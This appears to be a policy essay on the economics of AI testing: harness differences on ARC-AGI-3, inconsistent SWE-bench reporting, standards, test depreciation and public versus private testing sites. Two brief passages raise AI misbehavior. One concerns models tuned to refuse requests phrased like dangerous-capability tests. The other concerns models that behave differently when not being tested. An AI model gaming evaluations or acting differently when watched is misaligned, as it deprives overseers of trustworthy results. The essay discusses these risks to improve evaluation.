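In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays small games without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes two set-ups for the test. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that the developer built for its own model.

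Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results for recent models under both:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the set-up but lists the other two models' adapter scores.

Claude leads by 11 points in one column and trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2 in the other. Comparing Claude's standard score with Astra's adapted one would make Astra look 19 points ahead. The adapter also brings all three models close to the maximum score, so the choice of harness affects whether the test can still distinguish between them.

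The gap between the two columns ranges from 16 to 48 points, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. The gap also depends on other settings. On the standard harness, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, its scores ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent.

Comparisons had already gone wrong in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported new results for GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained with settings like those in the adapter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score, 38.3 per cent, with 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI had used the public games, while the Opus 5 score came from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The public games seem to be easier. *Frontier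 Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, on the official harness, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the unpublished set.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, called the use of different settings "a potential parity issue" but accepted it as long as developers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, but the scores sometimes appear elsewhere without them. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score without mentioning the set-up.

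The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its customers have. A government worried about misuse needs the adapter results more, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker software.

### Seven ways to run SWE-bench Verified

Results can also drift apart when all the developers use the same test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post by Benjamin Arnav, who also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, records how developers ran those 500 programming tasks:

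| Model | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks; command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 tasks; average of 4 trials |
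| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks; average of 10 trials; command line, file tool and submit tool |

Some of these differences affect scores much more than others. Averaging over more trials makes a score less variable but doesn't bias it up or down. If 100 of the 500 tasks are toss-ups for a model and the rest are certain, chance moves the score by about 1 percentage point on a single run, 0.45 on an average of 5 runs and 0.2 on an average of 25. Leaving out tasks can change a score more. A model that solves 80 per cent of 477 tasks could score anything from 76.3 to 80.9 per cent on the full 500, depending on how it does on the missing 23.

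The number of attempts matters more when the final answer is the one that most attempts gave. OpenAI used this method on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the method and added tools.

Arnav suspects that many such changes have mundane causes. For example, some trials fail in the rush before a launch, and nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them. But developers also have less to gain from comparable scores than the people who read them. In Katz and Shapiro's model of firms deciding whether to make their products compatible, those with large networks or good reputations tend to resist, because compatibility would share their advantage with rivals. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it makes society worse off overall.

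The model also shows how much of the gain firms miss. If n identical firms sell z units in total, their joint profit is z²/n and their customers' surplus is z²/2. Compatibility raises z, and the firms' share of the resulting gain is

(1/n) / (1/n + 1/2) = 2/(n + 2)

Three firms together would keep two-fifths of the gain from a common standard, so they would reject one that cost half its total value. The exact fraction depends on the model's straight-line demand curve, and the model fits AI testing only loosely because developers give their scores away and earn money from their AI systems. But developers would probably also reject some standards worth more than they cost, since much of the value of comparable scores goes to customers, regulators and researchers.

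### Why ten users can stay with the worse harness

People may fail to adopt a common new method even when they would all prefer it, a problem Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed in 1985. Suppose ten testers use an old harness. Each gets 10 from the harness itself and 2 for every other tester who uses it, for a total of 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. A new harness is worth 22 on its own, plus the same 2 for every other user. If all ten move, each gets 22 + 18 = 40. But a tester who moves alone gets only 22, less than the 28 from staying, and so stays.

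| Others who have moved | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 22 |
| 1 | 26 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 |

The first tester to move loses 6 and the second loses 2, until the others arrive. Once those two have moved, the third gains by following, and so does everyone after that. A grant of slightly more than 8 would therefore be enough to start a change worth 10 × 12 = 120 to the group.

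Even that grant may be unnecessary. Farrell and Saloner found that if everyone knows that all the others prefer the new standard, the first user can switch, confident that the rest will follow. Users get stuck when each is unsure what the others want and they all wait. Meeting to state their preferences might solve this, if they do agree.

Old scores don't carry over to the new harness, so testers may have to run earlier models again. If this costs each of them more than 12, they are right to keep the old harness. Expectations can also lead a group to switch to a worse harness. If the new one were worth only 5 by itself, a tester who expected the other nine to move would still go with them, getting 5 + 18 = 23 instead of the 10 from staying alone. All ten would end up with 23 each, down from 28.

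### Standards for software, records and procedure

Inspect, the British institute's open-source harness, standardises how a tester writes a task, connects the model to its tools and scores the answer, so another group can run the same task on its own machines. But two teams using Inspect can still choose different questions, token limits and numbers of attempts, and these choices can greatly change a score.

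Every Eval Ever standardises how test results are recorded. The project belongs to EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the AI research group EleutherAI, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. The project defines which details a record should contain and supplies software to check them. It also converts logs from several harnesses, including Inspect and Stanford's HELM, according to Hugging Face. This avoids most of the lock-in problem, because testers can keep their old harness and still share results with people who use another. A converter can't make two different runs equivalent or recover a setting that nobody wrote down, but it can show readers that the runs differed. The record should also include the cost of each run. In one $22,000 study, the most expensive way of setting up an agent cost 33 times as much as the cheapest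 on identical tasks.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, standardises how organisations plan an assessment. Its four-stage method starts with what an organisation wants to know and ends with a set of tests chosen to fit that purpose. Customised tests are sensible for a hospital or a bank with unusual needs, but two organisations that both follow the method may well end up with scores that nobody can compare. In the draft, NIST also asks for comments on how to define the basic terms of AI testing.

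The international network of government testing institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions, which NIST announced. The list can help make the members' methods more alike, but they have yet to settle the open questions.

None of these efforts gives readers of launch announcements what they most need, which is results from the same questions under the same conditions for every model. Arnav wants outside organisations to run the tests before release, using a standard set-up and, if the developer asks, the developer's own as well. He suggests that, until then, developers agree on shared methods for public tests and publish a joint report that scores both current and retired models. His precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first said its tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months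 later. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has also changed its tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

### What a popular test costs its users

A developer can spend money on raising its score without improving the model, for example by training it on questions similar to those in the test. This pays better when more people rely on the test. Suppose that raising a score by t points this way costs £0.5m × t², and that each customer who relies on the test brings in £0.5m per point. With n customers, the developer stops when another point costs as much as it earns, at t = n/2. If ten customers are spread evenly over five tests, each score is 1 point too high. If all ten use the same test, its score is 5 points too high, and the developer has spent £12.5m on tuning instead of £2.5m.

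If every developer tunes its models to the test equally, the ranking stays the same, but a regulator who compares the scores with a fixed threshold will still misjudge the models. Developers would rather score low on tests of dangerous abilities, so they are tempted to train a model to refuse requests that take the exact form used in the standard test.

Results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, show how far specialisation can go. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a winning entry that relied heavily on artificially generated data and scored 24 per cent. Faisal reports that a year later a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent. ARC Prize's table lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose commercial model, at 10.3 per cent. The small model, which can presumably do little else, therefore scored higher than a general-purpose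 one on a test of general reasoning, though the two may not have faced the same puzzles. The contest rewards specialised entries, so the competitors broke no rules.

Hidden questions limit this kind of tuning, but many popular tests have none. Hugging Face cites a 2024 review of 17 benchmarks for AI agents, in which 7 had no hidden questions and another 5 had hidden tasks that were too similar to the public ones or otherwise unsuitable.

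A shared test also spreads its faults to everyone who uses it. In the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. A shared harness, the software that runs a model on a test, can also understate what the model can do. In July 2026, anyone who relied on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play the games. The same model scored 95 per cent on the public games using software by Zeng and colleagues that has it write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happens. Some of that came from a rule that gave the model a second run on games where it did badly and kept the better score, but the rise from 13 per cent is far too large for this to be the main explanation.

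Regulators who share a test also share its misses. If the test misses a certain danger one time in five, ten regulators who rely on it will all miss that danger in the same fifth of cases, and none will have a conflicting result that might make the others look again.

Having many tests is only a partial remedy. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmarks are not very independent of one another, so the same trend across 20 of them may be weaker evidence than it looks. It is therefore better to standardise the records and the reference set-up but pay different groups to write different questions. This keeps most of the benefit of comparing results and gives developers less reason to tune their models to any one set of questions.

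### A common standard without a common building

Some economists doubt that network effects need government action. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many of them. ARC Prize is an example of this, because it owns its test, decides how to run it and publishes both scores without government involvement. But it controls only its own leaderboard. Nobody has comparable control over how developers report SWE-bench results, and the best-known developers have the least to gain from an agreement. In a survey of the research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and they favour careful public policy to promote compatibility.

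Such a policy could be cheap for AI testing. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best standard run and $19,000 on its best run with the adapter. Scoring ten such models both ways would cost about $450,000, less than 5 per cent of the up to $10 million that Congress gave the US testing centre for the year. A government could also pay to maintain the record format and rescore old models when a standard changes, or just bring developers together to agree on a reference set-up. It could make complete records a condition of its own contracts with developers, which would extend Arnav's suggestion that large buyers insist on outside testing.

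Using the same tests does not require the government to own a testing facility. Testers can already run Inspect on their own machines and convert the results to a common format. The case for a publicly owned site has to rest on other needs, such as containing dangerous models or keeping test questions secret.

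## Where the comparison with roads and power grids fails

A government can't use the returns on roads and power grids to predict the return on a testing site, though it may still have good reasons to own one. Economists have estimated the returns to public capital for nearly forty years, but those estimates depend on features of roads and pipes that AI tests mostly lack.

### What a road adds to output

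The usual starting point is a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from its inputs. The basic version has two inputs, private capital K and labour L. Studies of infrastructure add the stock of public capital, G, as a third:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × G^c

Y is private output, and A stands for technology and anything else that makes the inputs more productive. The exponent c is an elasticity, which means that if public capital grows by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same, output grows by about c per cent. Aschauer's *Is Public Expenditure Productive?* (1989) puts c at about 0.4 for the United States. Streets, highways, airports, sewers and water systems explained the most about productivity, and military capital explained little.

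That is a very large effect. An extra dollar of public capital adds c × Y/G to output each year. With c at 0.39 and output at 2.6 times the public capital stock, that is about $1. The Federal Highway Administration's *Production Function Methods* puts the implied return at 100 per cent or more, which would mean that a new road pays for itself within a year.

Besides suspecting reverse causation, critics objected that the link between road-building and productivity growth could be coincidental, since both slowed in the United States in the early 1970s. Robert Eisner's findings, which the Federal Highway Administration cites, added to the doubt. States with more public capital per person produced more per person, but a state didn't produce more in the years when it added capital. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Infrastructure Investment* (Ramey 2020) shows that estimates also tend to be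 too high when governments choose the best amount to build.

Fernald (1999), in *Roads to Prosperity?*, tested these objections by comparing industries. If roads raise productivity, industries that use many vehicles should benefit most, but they should look no different from the rest if rich countries simply build more roads or if two trends happened to change at the same time. Across 29 American industries from 1953 to 1989, productivity growth in the vehicle-heavy ones did rise and fall more with road-building. The 1997 version of the paper estimates that public investment added about 1 percentage point more to yearly productivity growth before 1973 than after, which is most of the 1.3-point slowdown. But Fernald concluded that this was a one-time gain, since a second interstate network would not be highly productive.

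Later estimates are mostly well below Aschauer's. Bom and Ligthart (2014), in *What Have We Learned from Three Decades of Research*, combined 578 estimates from 68 studies and found an average elasticity of 0.106. For capital supplied by central government, they found 0.083 in the short run and 0.122 in the long run, and nearly double that for core infrastructure supplied locally. Another meta-analysis, *Is Public Capital Productive?*, reports 0.13 and 0.16. Herrera Aguilera, Hurlin and Isaka (2025), in *Revisiting Public Capital Needs*, found about 0.20 across 166 countries. Public capital does seem to raise output, but economists still dispute by how much.

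None of these figures applies to AI testing. If the US testing centre's $10m were treated as its stock of public capital, an elasticity of 0.1 would imply that doubling that stock raises the output of a $30 trillion economy by 7 per cent, or over $2 trillion. This result is absurd because the estimates describe moderate changes in large stocks of roads and pipes, not changes in a stock that starts near zero.

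The studies also measure private output, but safety tests are mostly meant to prevent harm, and output figures don't show disasters that were prevented. Fernald had 36 years of data, whereas governments began testing frontier models in 2023. His method might one day work for AI testing, by comparing industries that depend on AI to different degrees. For now, only his network argument is useful. It doesn't provide an estimate, but it raises the question of how much another testing site would add to the existing ones.

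### A half-life of nine months

The yearly cost of owning an asset is

(r + δ)K

where K is now the value of the asset, r is the interest rate and δ is the share of its value that it loses each year. At 4 per cent interest, a $100m road that loses 2 per cent a year costs $6m a year. A $100m test suite that loses 60 per cent costs $64m, of which $60m goes on replacing what has worn out.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the depreciation rates it uses in the national accounts, but the rate for the test suite is an assumption.

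| Asset | Loss of value a year | Service life | Yearly cost per $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government building | 1.8% | 50 years | $5.8m |
| Highway | 2.0% | 45 years | $6.0m |
| Power transmission equipment | 5% | 33 years | $9.0m |
| Custom software | 33% | 5 years | $37m |
| Prepackaged software | 55% | 3 years | $59m |
| Test suite | 60% | 2¾ years | $64m |

At these rates, a highway takes 34 years to lose half its value and a test suite takes nine months. A testing site contains both long-lived and short-lived assets. If it has a $60m building and $40m of tests, the building accounts for 60 per cent of the purchase price but 12 per cent of the yearly cost.

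Even the 45-year life used for roads is uncertain. Kornfeld and Fraumeni (2024), in *How Should We Measure Infrastructure?*, trace it to a survey of seven state agencies. When they gave bridges, resurfacing and new roads separate depreciation rates, the estimated value of American roads fell by about 22 per cent. Nobody has done similar work for AI tests.

Recent scores suggest how quickly tests can become outdated. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games was faster. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March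 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard set-up according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, or 81.2 per cent according to Faisal.

A rising score doesn't always mean that a test is losing value, though. Esposito and Zhang write a question's power to tell models apart as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how much developers have trained or tuned their models on the question. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals ability, so a question is of little use while every model fails it, then becomes useful, and finally saturates, meaning it stops being useful because every model passes it.

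In the simplest model of test scores, all questions are equally hard and an AI system gets each one right with probability p. A small gain in ability then raises the score in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.024 at a score of 2.5 per cent and 0.242 at 41.3 per cent. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in the test's first 13 months, which made it ten times as sensitive to small gains in ability. If ability keeps rising at the same rate, the best score will take about 17 months to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the range in which the test is most informative. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-3 gives six months at most. Both estimates are rough, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the ARC score also depends on the number of actions.

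The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates the annual depreciation rate for software by dividing 1.65 by its service life in years, so a rate of 60 per cent implies a life of two years and nine months. Tests of the most capable models may not stay useful that long. Older tests can still be used to check cheaper models and to compare new results with old ones, so a whole test suite should lose value more slowly than its hardest tests.

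In Esposito and Zhang's equation for the decay and renewal of validity, δ is the share of validity lost each year, so a test's keeper must add 100 × δ units a year to hold validity at 100. That is 60 units if the test loses 60 per cent a year, compared with 2 for a road that loses 2 per cent. In their model, δ rises as AI models improve. If it rose from 60 to 75 per cent and the keeper still added 60 units a year, validity would settle at 80. If the keeper stopped adding questions when validity was 100 and δ was 60 per cent, 16 units would be left after two years, while a neglected road would still have 96.

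Slow public spending does more damage when assets go out of date this fast. Ramey reports that agencies had spent 11 per cent of the highway money in the American stimulus law of February 2009 by the end of that June, and just over half by the end of June 2010, even though the law favoured projects that were ready to start. A highway that opens two years late is still nearly as useful as planned, but a test designed for this year's models may be useless if it is delivered two years late.

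### What harder questions cost

Esposito and Zhang also claim that each replacement costs more than the last, and that the increases get larger. A useful question has to be about as hard as the best models can manage, so questions must get harder as models improve. Many people can write easy questions, but the hardest ones need someone who knows the field deeply, understands how AI systems fail and can defend an answer that other experts might dispute. They argue that ten thousand less skilled writers can't replace a hundred such people.

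Their model assumes this steep rise in cost, and they support the assumption with the micro1 wage data described earlier. On average, professionals working through the platform earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 per cent more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. Because micro1 supplies these experts, it benefits if customers think they are scarce. The full wage study was still in preparation when the paper came out.

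Pay also rises fairly modestly with difficulty. A specialist whose main job pays $100 an hour would get about $100 for routine work and up to $150 for the hardest work, so higher premiums can raise the cost of a question by at most half. The cost can rise further only if questions take more hours or need people with better-paid main jobs, and the paper doesn't measure either over time.

AI could reverse the trend, since the models that can easily answer old questions can also help write new ones. This should work best when the writer can build the answer into the question. For example, a tester can have a model hide a flaw in a large program, and can make the task harder by enlarging the program. The tester knows the correct answer from the start, so making the task harder takes little human time. When experts have to judge the answer, a model can draft the question but can't reliably check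 an answer at the limit of its own ability. It may also write questions that favor models like itself.

Suppose each generation of models doubles the expert hours that a new question would need without AI. To keep the actual expert hours per question from rising, AI has to do half the work in the first generation, three-quarters in the second and seven-eighths in the third. That seems achievable for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. It seems much less likely for questions about medical judgement or biological weapons, where mistakes are harder to spot. Using AI to write questions could therefore lower a public tester's total bill, with most of the remaining spending going to subjects that still need experts.

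### Build now, wait or rent

Planners can usually forecast road traffic reasonably well because it changes slowly. A government planning a testing site in late 2026 has to guess which dangers will matter in 2028 and whether developers will cooperate. Building too early can be an expensive mistake, because a half-used containment facility will sell for little.

Suppose a site costs $100m and will turn out to be worth either $160m or $40m, with equal odds. Its expected value is $100m, so building now gains nothing on average. If the government waits a year and learns which value is right, it can build only if the site is worth $160m. It then has a half chance of gaining $60m, which is $30m on average, or $28.8m in today's money at 4 per cent interest. Economists call this average gain the option value of waiting.

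Waiting also means a year without the site's test results. Building now is better than waiting if the value of those results, R, is more than $28.8m. R should include the value of preventing irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous model for anyone to download. A 1 per cent chance that the first year's tests would prevent a $3bn loss is worth $30m, which is enough to justify building now.

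| Choice | Average gain in today's money |
|---|---|
| Build the whole site now | R |
| Wait a year, then decide | $28.8m |
| Build a quarter now, and the rest only if the site proves valuable | $21.6m + the quarter's first-year results |
| Rent for a year at price q, then decide | $28.8m + R − q |

The third row assumes that a quarter of the site costs $25m and has a quarter of the value. If it also produced only a quarter of the first-year results, building in stages would never beat both of the simpler choices. But a small site can test the riskiest models first. If it captures half of R, building in stages is best when R is between about $14m and $43m. Small sites may cost more for their size, and if the first quarter of the site costs $30m instead of $25m, the range shrinks to $24m to $33m.

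Renting is better than building now if the rent is below $28.8m, and better than waiting if the results are worth more than the rent. A $100m building should rent for about $6m plus running costs, according to the formula for yearly cost. Processors and ordinary offices are easy to rent, but a government will find it much harder to rent a site built to contain dangerous models. It may therefore have to start with a small one of its own.

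All this assumes that the government will learn the site's value by waiting. If it can learn this only by running tests and seeing whether anyone acts on the results, it learns nothing from a year's delay, and a small trial is worth more than the table suggests. The case for waiting also applies mainly to buildings. Buying a set of test questions that will lose most of its value within a year commits the government to very little, and postponing the purchase saves almost nothing except the money.

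### Testing a company that can say no

Testing an AI model before release requires the developer's consent, and the developer may be better off if the test finds nothing. Bridge inspectors don't need comparable consent, and drivers want them to find any cracks. Economic models of roads don't account for such a conflict of interest because road users have no similar reason to want a bad road.

A public testing site is less valuable than its capacity suggests when developers can choose whether to give it access to their models. If four leading developers each have a 90 per cent chance of renewing their agreements each year, and decide independently, the site will have access to all four developers' models in about 66 per cent of years. Refusals probably won't be random, since a developer has more reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

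A developer also gains bargaining power once the site is built. The government can reject poor terms before construction, but afterwards it owns a $100m building that is worth little without models to test. It may then accept fewer testing days or stricter secrecy to keep the building in use. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and the usual remedy is to settle the terms before spending the money.

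Official status can make matters worse, because it raises the reward for influencing a test. If government backing doubles the commercial value of each point scored, then in Esposito and Zhang's model the test has to be twice as hard to influence to keep the temptation the same. A publicly funded testing facility therefore needs more independence than a private leaderboard.

A model may have learned in training to do well on safety tests, as Ajeya Cotra has warned, so its results may not show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Civil engineering has no equivalent problem, since a bridge carries the same weight whether or not an inspector is watching.

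Testers need no one's consent to run models that anyone can download, and they can buy ordinary access to most commercial models after release. They depend most on developers for access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards. Testing these would do the most to justify the cost of a publicly owned site.

### A budget made up mostly of salaries

A road keeps carrying traffic after the engineers who designed it leave. A testing facility depends more on its specialists, who often leave for developers that pay more. They take with them much of the facility's useful knowledge, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task or the task itself was faulty, and the test questions they leave behind become outdated.

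When spending on testers rises, the amount of testing grows by less, at least at first, because some of the money goes to higher pay. If 10 per cent higher pay attracts about 5 per cent more testers, a 30 per cent increase in total salary spending would raise pay by 19 per cent and the number of testers by only 9 per cent. A public site might also recruit many of those people from METR or Apollo Research, which would move testing from one place to another.

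Esposito and Zhang note that such expertise takes years of professional practice to form and that higher pay can't speed this up much. Training programmes and secondments from hospitals or security agencies would enlarge the pool of experts slowly, but they would probably increase the amount of testing in five years' time more than a larger building would. AI systems that do more of the routine work would help sooner, leaving the specialists to examine strange results.

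### Weather stations, kilograms and influenza

The comparison with roads fits secure premises and isolated networks, which last for years and are expensive to duplicate. Esposito and Zhang suggest comparing the rest of a testing facility to scientific measurement, such as the work of NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Other public services that collect information also resemble AI testing in some ways.

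| Service | How long a result stays useful | Does the thing measured adapt? | Who controls access to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Days | No | Nobody |
| Metrology, the science of measurement | Years or decades | No | Owners of instruments, who usually want a correct reading |
| Disease surveillance | Weeks to years | Yes | Hospitals and governments, which may lose by reporting |
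| AI testing | Often months | Yes | Developers, which may lose from a bad result |

Weather forecasting resembles AI testing in that its results go out of date quickly. A forecast is worthless within days, so governments pay for continuous observation and give away the results, which private companies build on. But forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, which has helped them improve for decades. AI testers rarely get such feedback. If a model they judged dangerous does no harm, they may have been wrong, the developer may have fixed it, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

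Metrology is a good model for keeping scores comparable, through work such as maintaining a record format and a reference harness, but a poor one for the tests themselves. One metal cylinder defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019, and no set of AI test questions will last nearly that long.

Disease surveillance is the closest match to frontier AI testing. Influenza viruses keep changing, so an international network of laboratories collects new samples all year, and the World Health Organization updates its vaccine advice twice a year. The work depends on trained staff who stay on in quiet years and on reports from people who may suffer for making them. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability in its own model could likewise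 lose customers to a rival that tested less carefully.

Many countries legally require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. Unlike most AI testers, health authorities in these countries don't have to rely on goodwill for their most important information.

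## Who should pay, and under what contract

American AI testing still depends on voluntary promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the promises set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the September accord behind the promises doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as a conflict of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the omission matters because companies normally choose and pay the auditors they hire.

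### Savings that a contract can't rule out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service with its own staff and when it should hire a private operator. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, the choice would make no difference. Their model therefore concerns what the contract leaves out. The manager of the service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, which changes the benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C:

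B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost through the savings, and β(i) is the value of improvements after paying for them. A private operator can make any saving that doesn't break the contract, and it keeps the money. To profit from an improvement, it has to persuade the government to pay more, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The manager gets half of the gain at most, and less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager, effort stops at these points:

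| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private operator | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′(e) − b′(e))/2 = 1 | λβ′(i)/2 = 1 |

In this model, the private operator cuts costs too much because it ignores b′(e), the marginal loss of quality from cost-cutting. The public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Private operation is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower than that of public operation.

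Suppose that spending £e million on the search for savings cuts a testing site's costs by £2√e million, and that every pound saved reduces the value of testing by 60 pence. A private operator who keeps all the savings spends £1m and saves £2m. The value of testing falls by £1.2m, so after the £1m spent on the search, society is £0.2m worse off. A public manager who receives half of the savings minus the lost value of testing spends only £0.04m and saves £0.4m, which leaves society £0.12m better off.

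| Quality lost per £1 saved | Society's gain, private operator | Society's gain, public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | £0.80m | £0.61m | £0.81m |
| 33p | £0.33m | £0.33m | £0.44m |
| 60p | −£0.20m | £0.12m | £0.16m |

Private operation is better here as long as each pound saved reduces quality by less than a third of a pound. If the public manager gets only a quarter of each gain, and there is as much scope for improvements as for savings, the break-even quality loss rises to 63 pence per pound saved.

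A contract for AI testing can specify the questions, the harness, the token limit and the number of attempts, but it can't easily require a specialist to follow up a strange result or invent a new attack after the first one fails. An operator could skip this work and still deliver every score it promised. The contract also can't simply demand accurate results, because building tests that measure what they should remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

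Hart and colleagues find a reasonably strong case for publicly run prisons, because a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards. They favour private supply for rubbish collection, where careless work does little damage, and for weapons, where new ideas are valuable and the buyer can check the product against performance requirements. Running a fixed benchmark with fixed settings is more like rubbish collection, writing new tests is more like designing weapons, and the open-ended search for dangerous abilities is more like guarding prisoners.

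It also resembles their example of foreign policy, in which the government keeps changing its instructions and would have to bargain with a contractor each time. The government wouldn't avoid this by owning the building. In the model, whoever decides matters the contract leaves open has the power, and a firm with a five-year right to run a public site would decide them for five years.

The argument for public operation is weaker if the government can't see quality either. Hart and colleagues assume that both sides notice when quality falls, although neither could prove it in court. A government that doesn't notice shallow testing can't forbid it, and an overworked public tester may also cut corners. Public staff at least don't keep the money they save, and neither do non-profit testers. Edward Glaeser and Shleifer argued in 2001 that owners who can't keep profits have less reason to cut quality.

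In Lindqvist's model, private firms are cheaper than public providers at low levels of quality but may be more expensive at high ones. Shleifer, in *State versus Private Ownership*, argues that contracts and regulation can achieve many social goals without public ownership, especially where suppliers compete or have reputations to protect. Hart and colleagues say that competition between hospitals does less good when buyers can't judge quality, and buyers of safety tests are in a similar position.

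All this assumes a public-spirited government. Hart and colleagues add that corrupt politicians will privatise too much, because they can sell contracts for bribes, and that politicians who reward their supporters with jobs will privatise too little. A government might also want a particular test result. This is a current concern in the United States, where, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office.

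### Factories that hired their own inspectors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling requires certain heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the normal cost of taking and analysing the samples.

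Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, working with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
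- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the best half 52,500.

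Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

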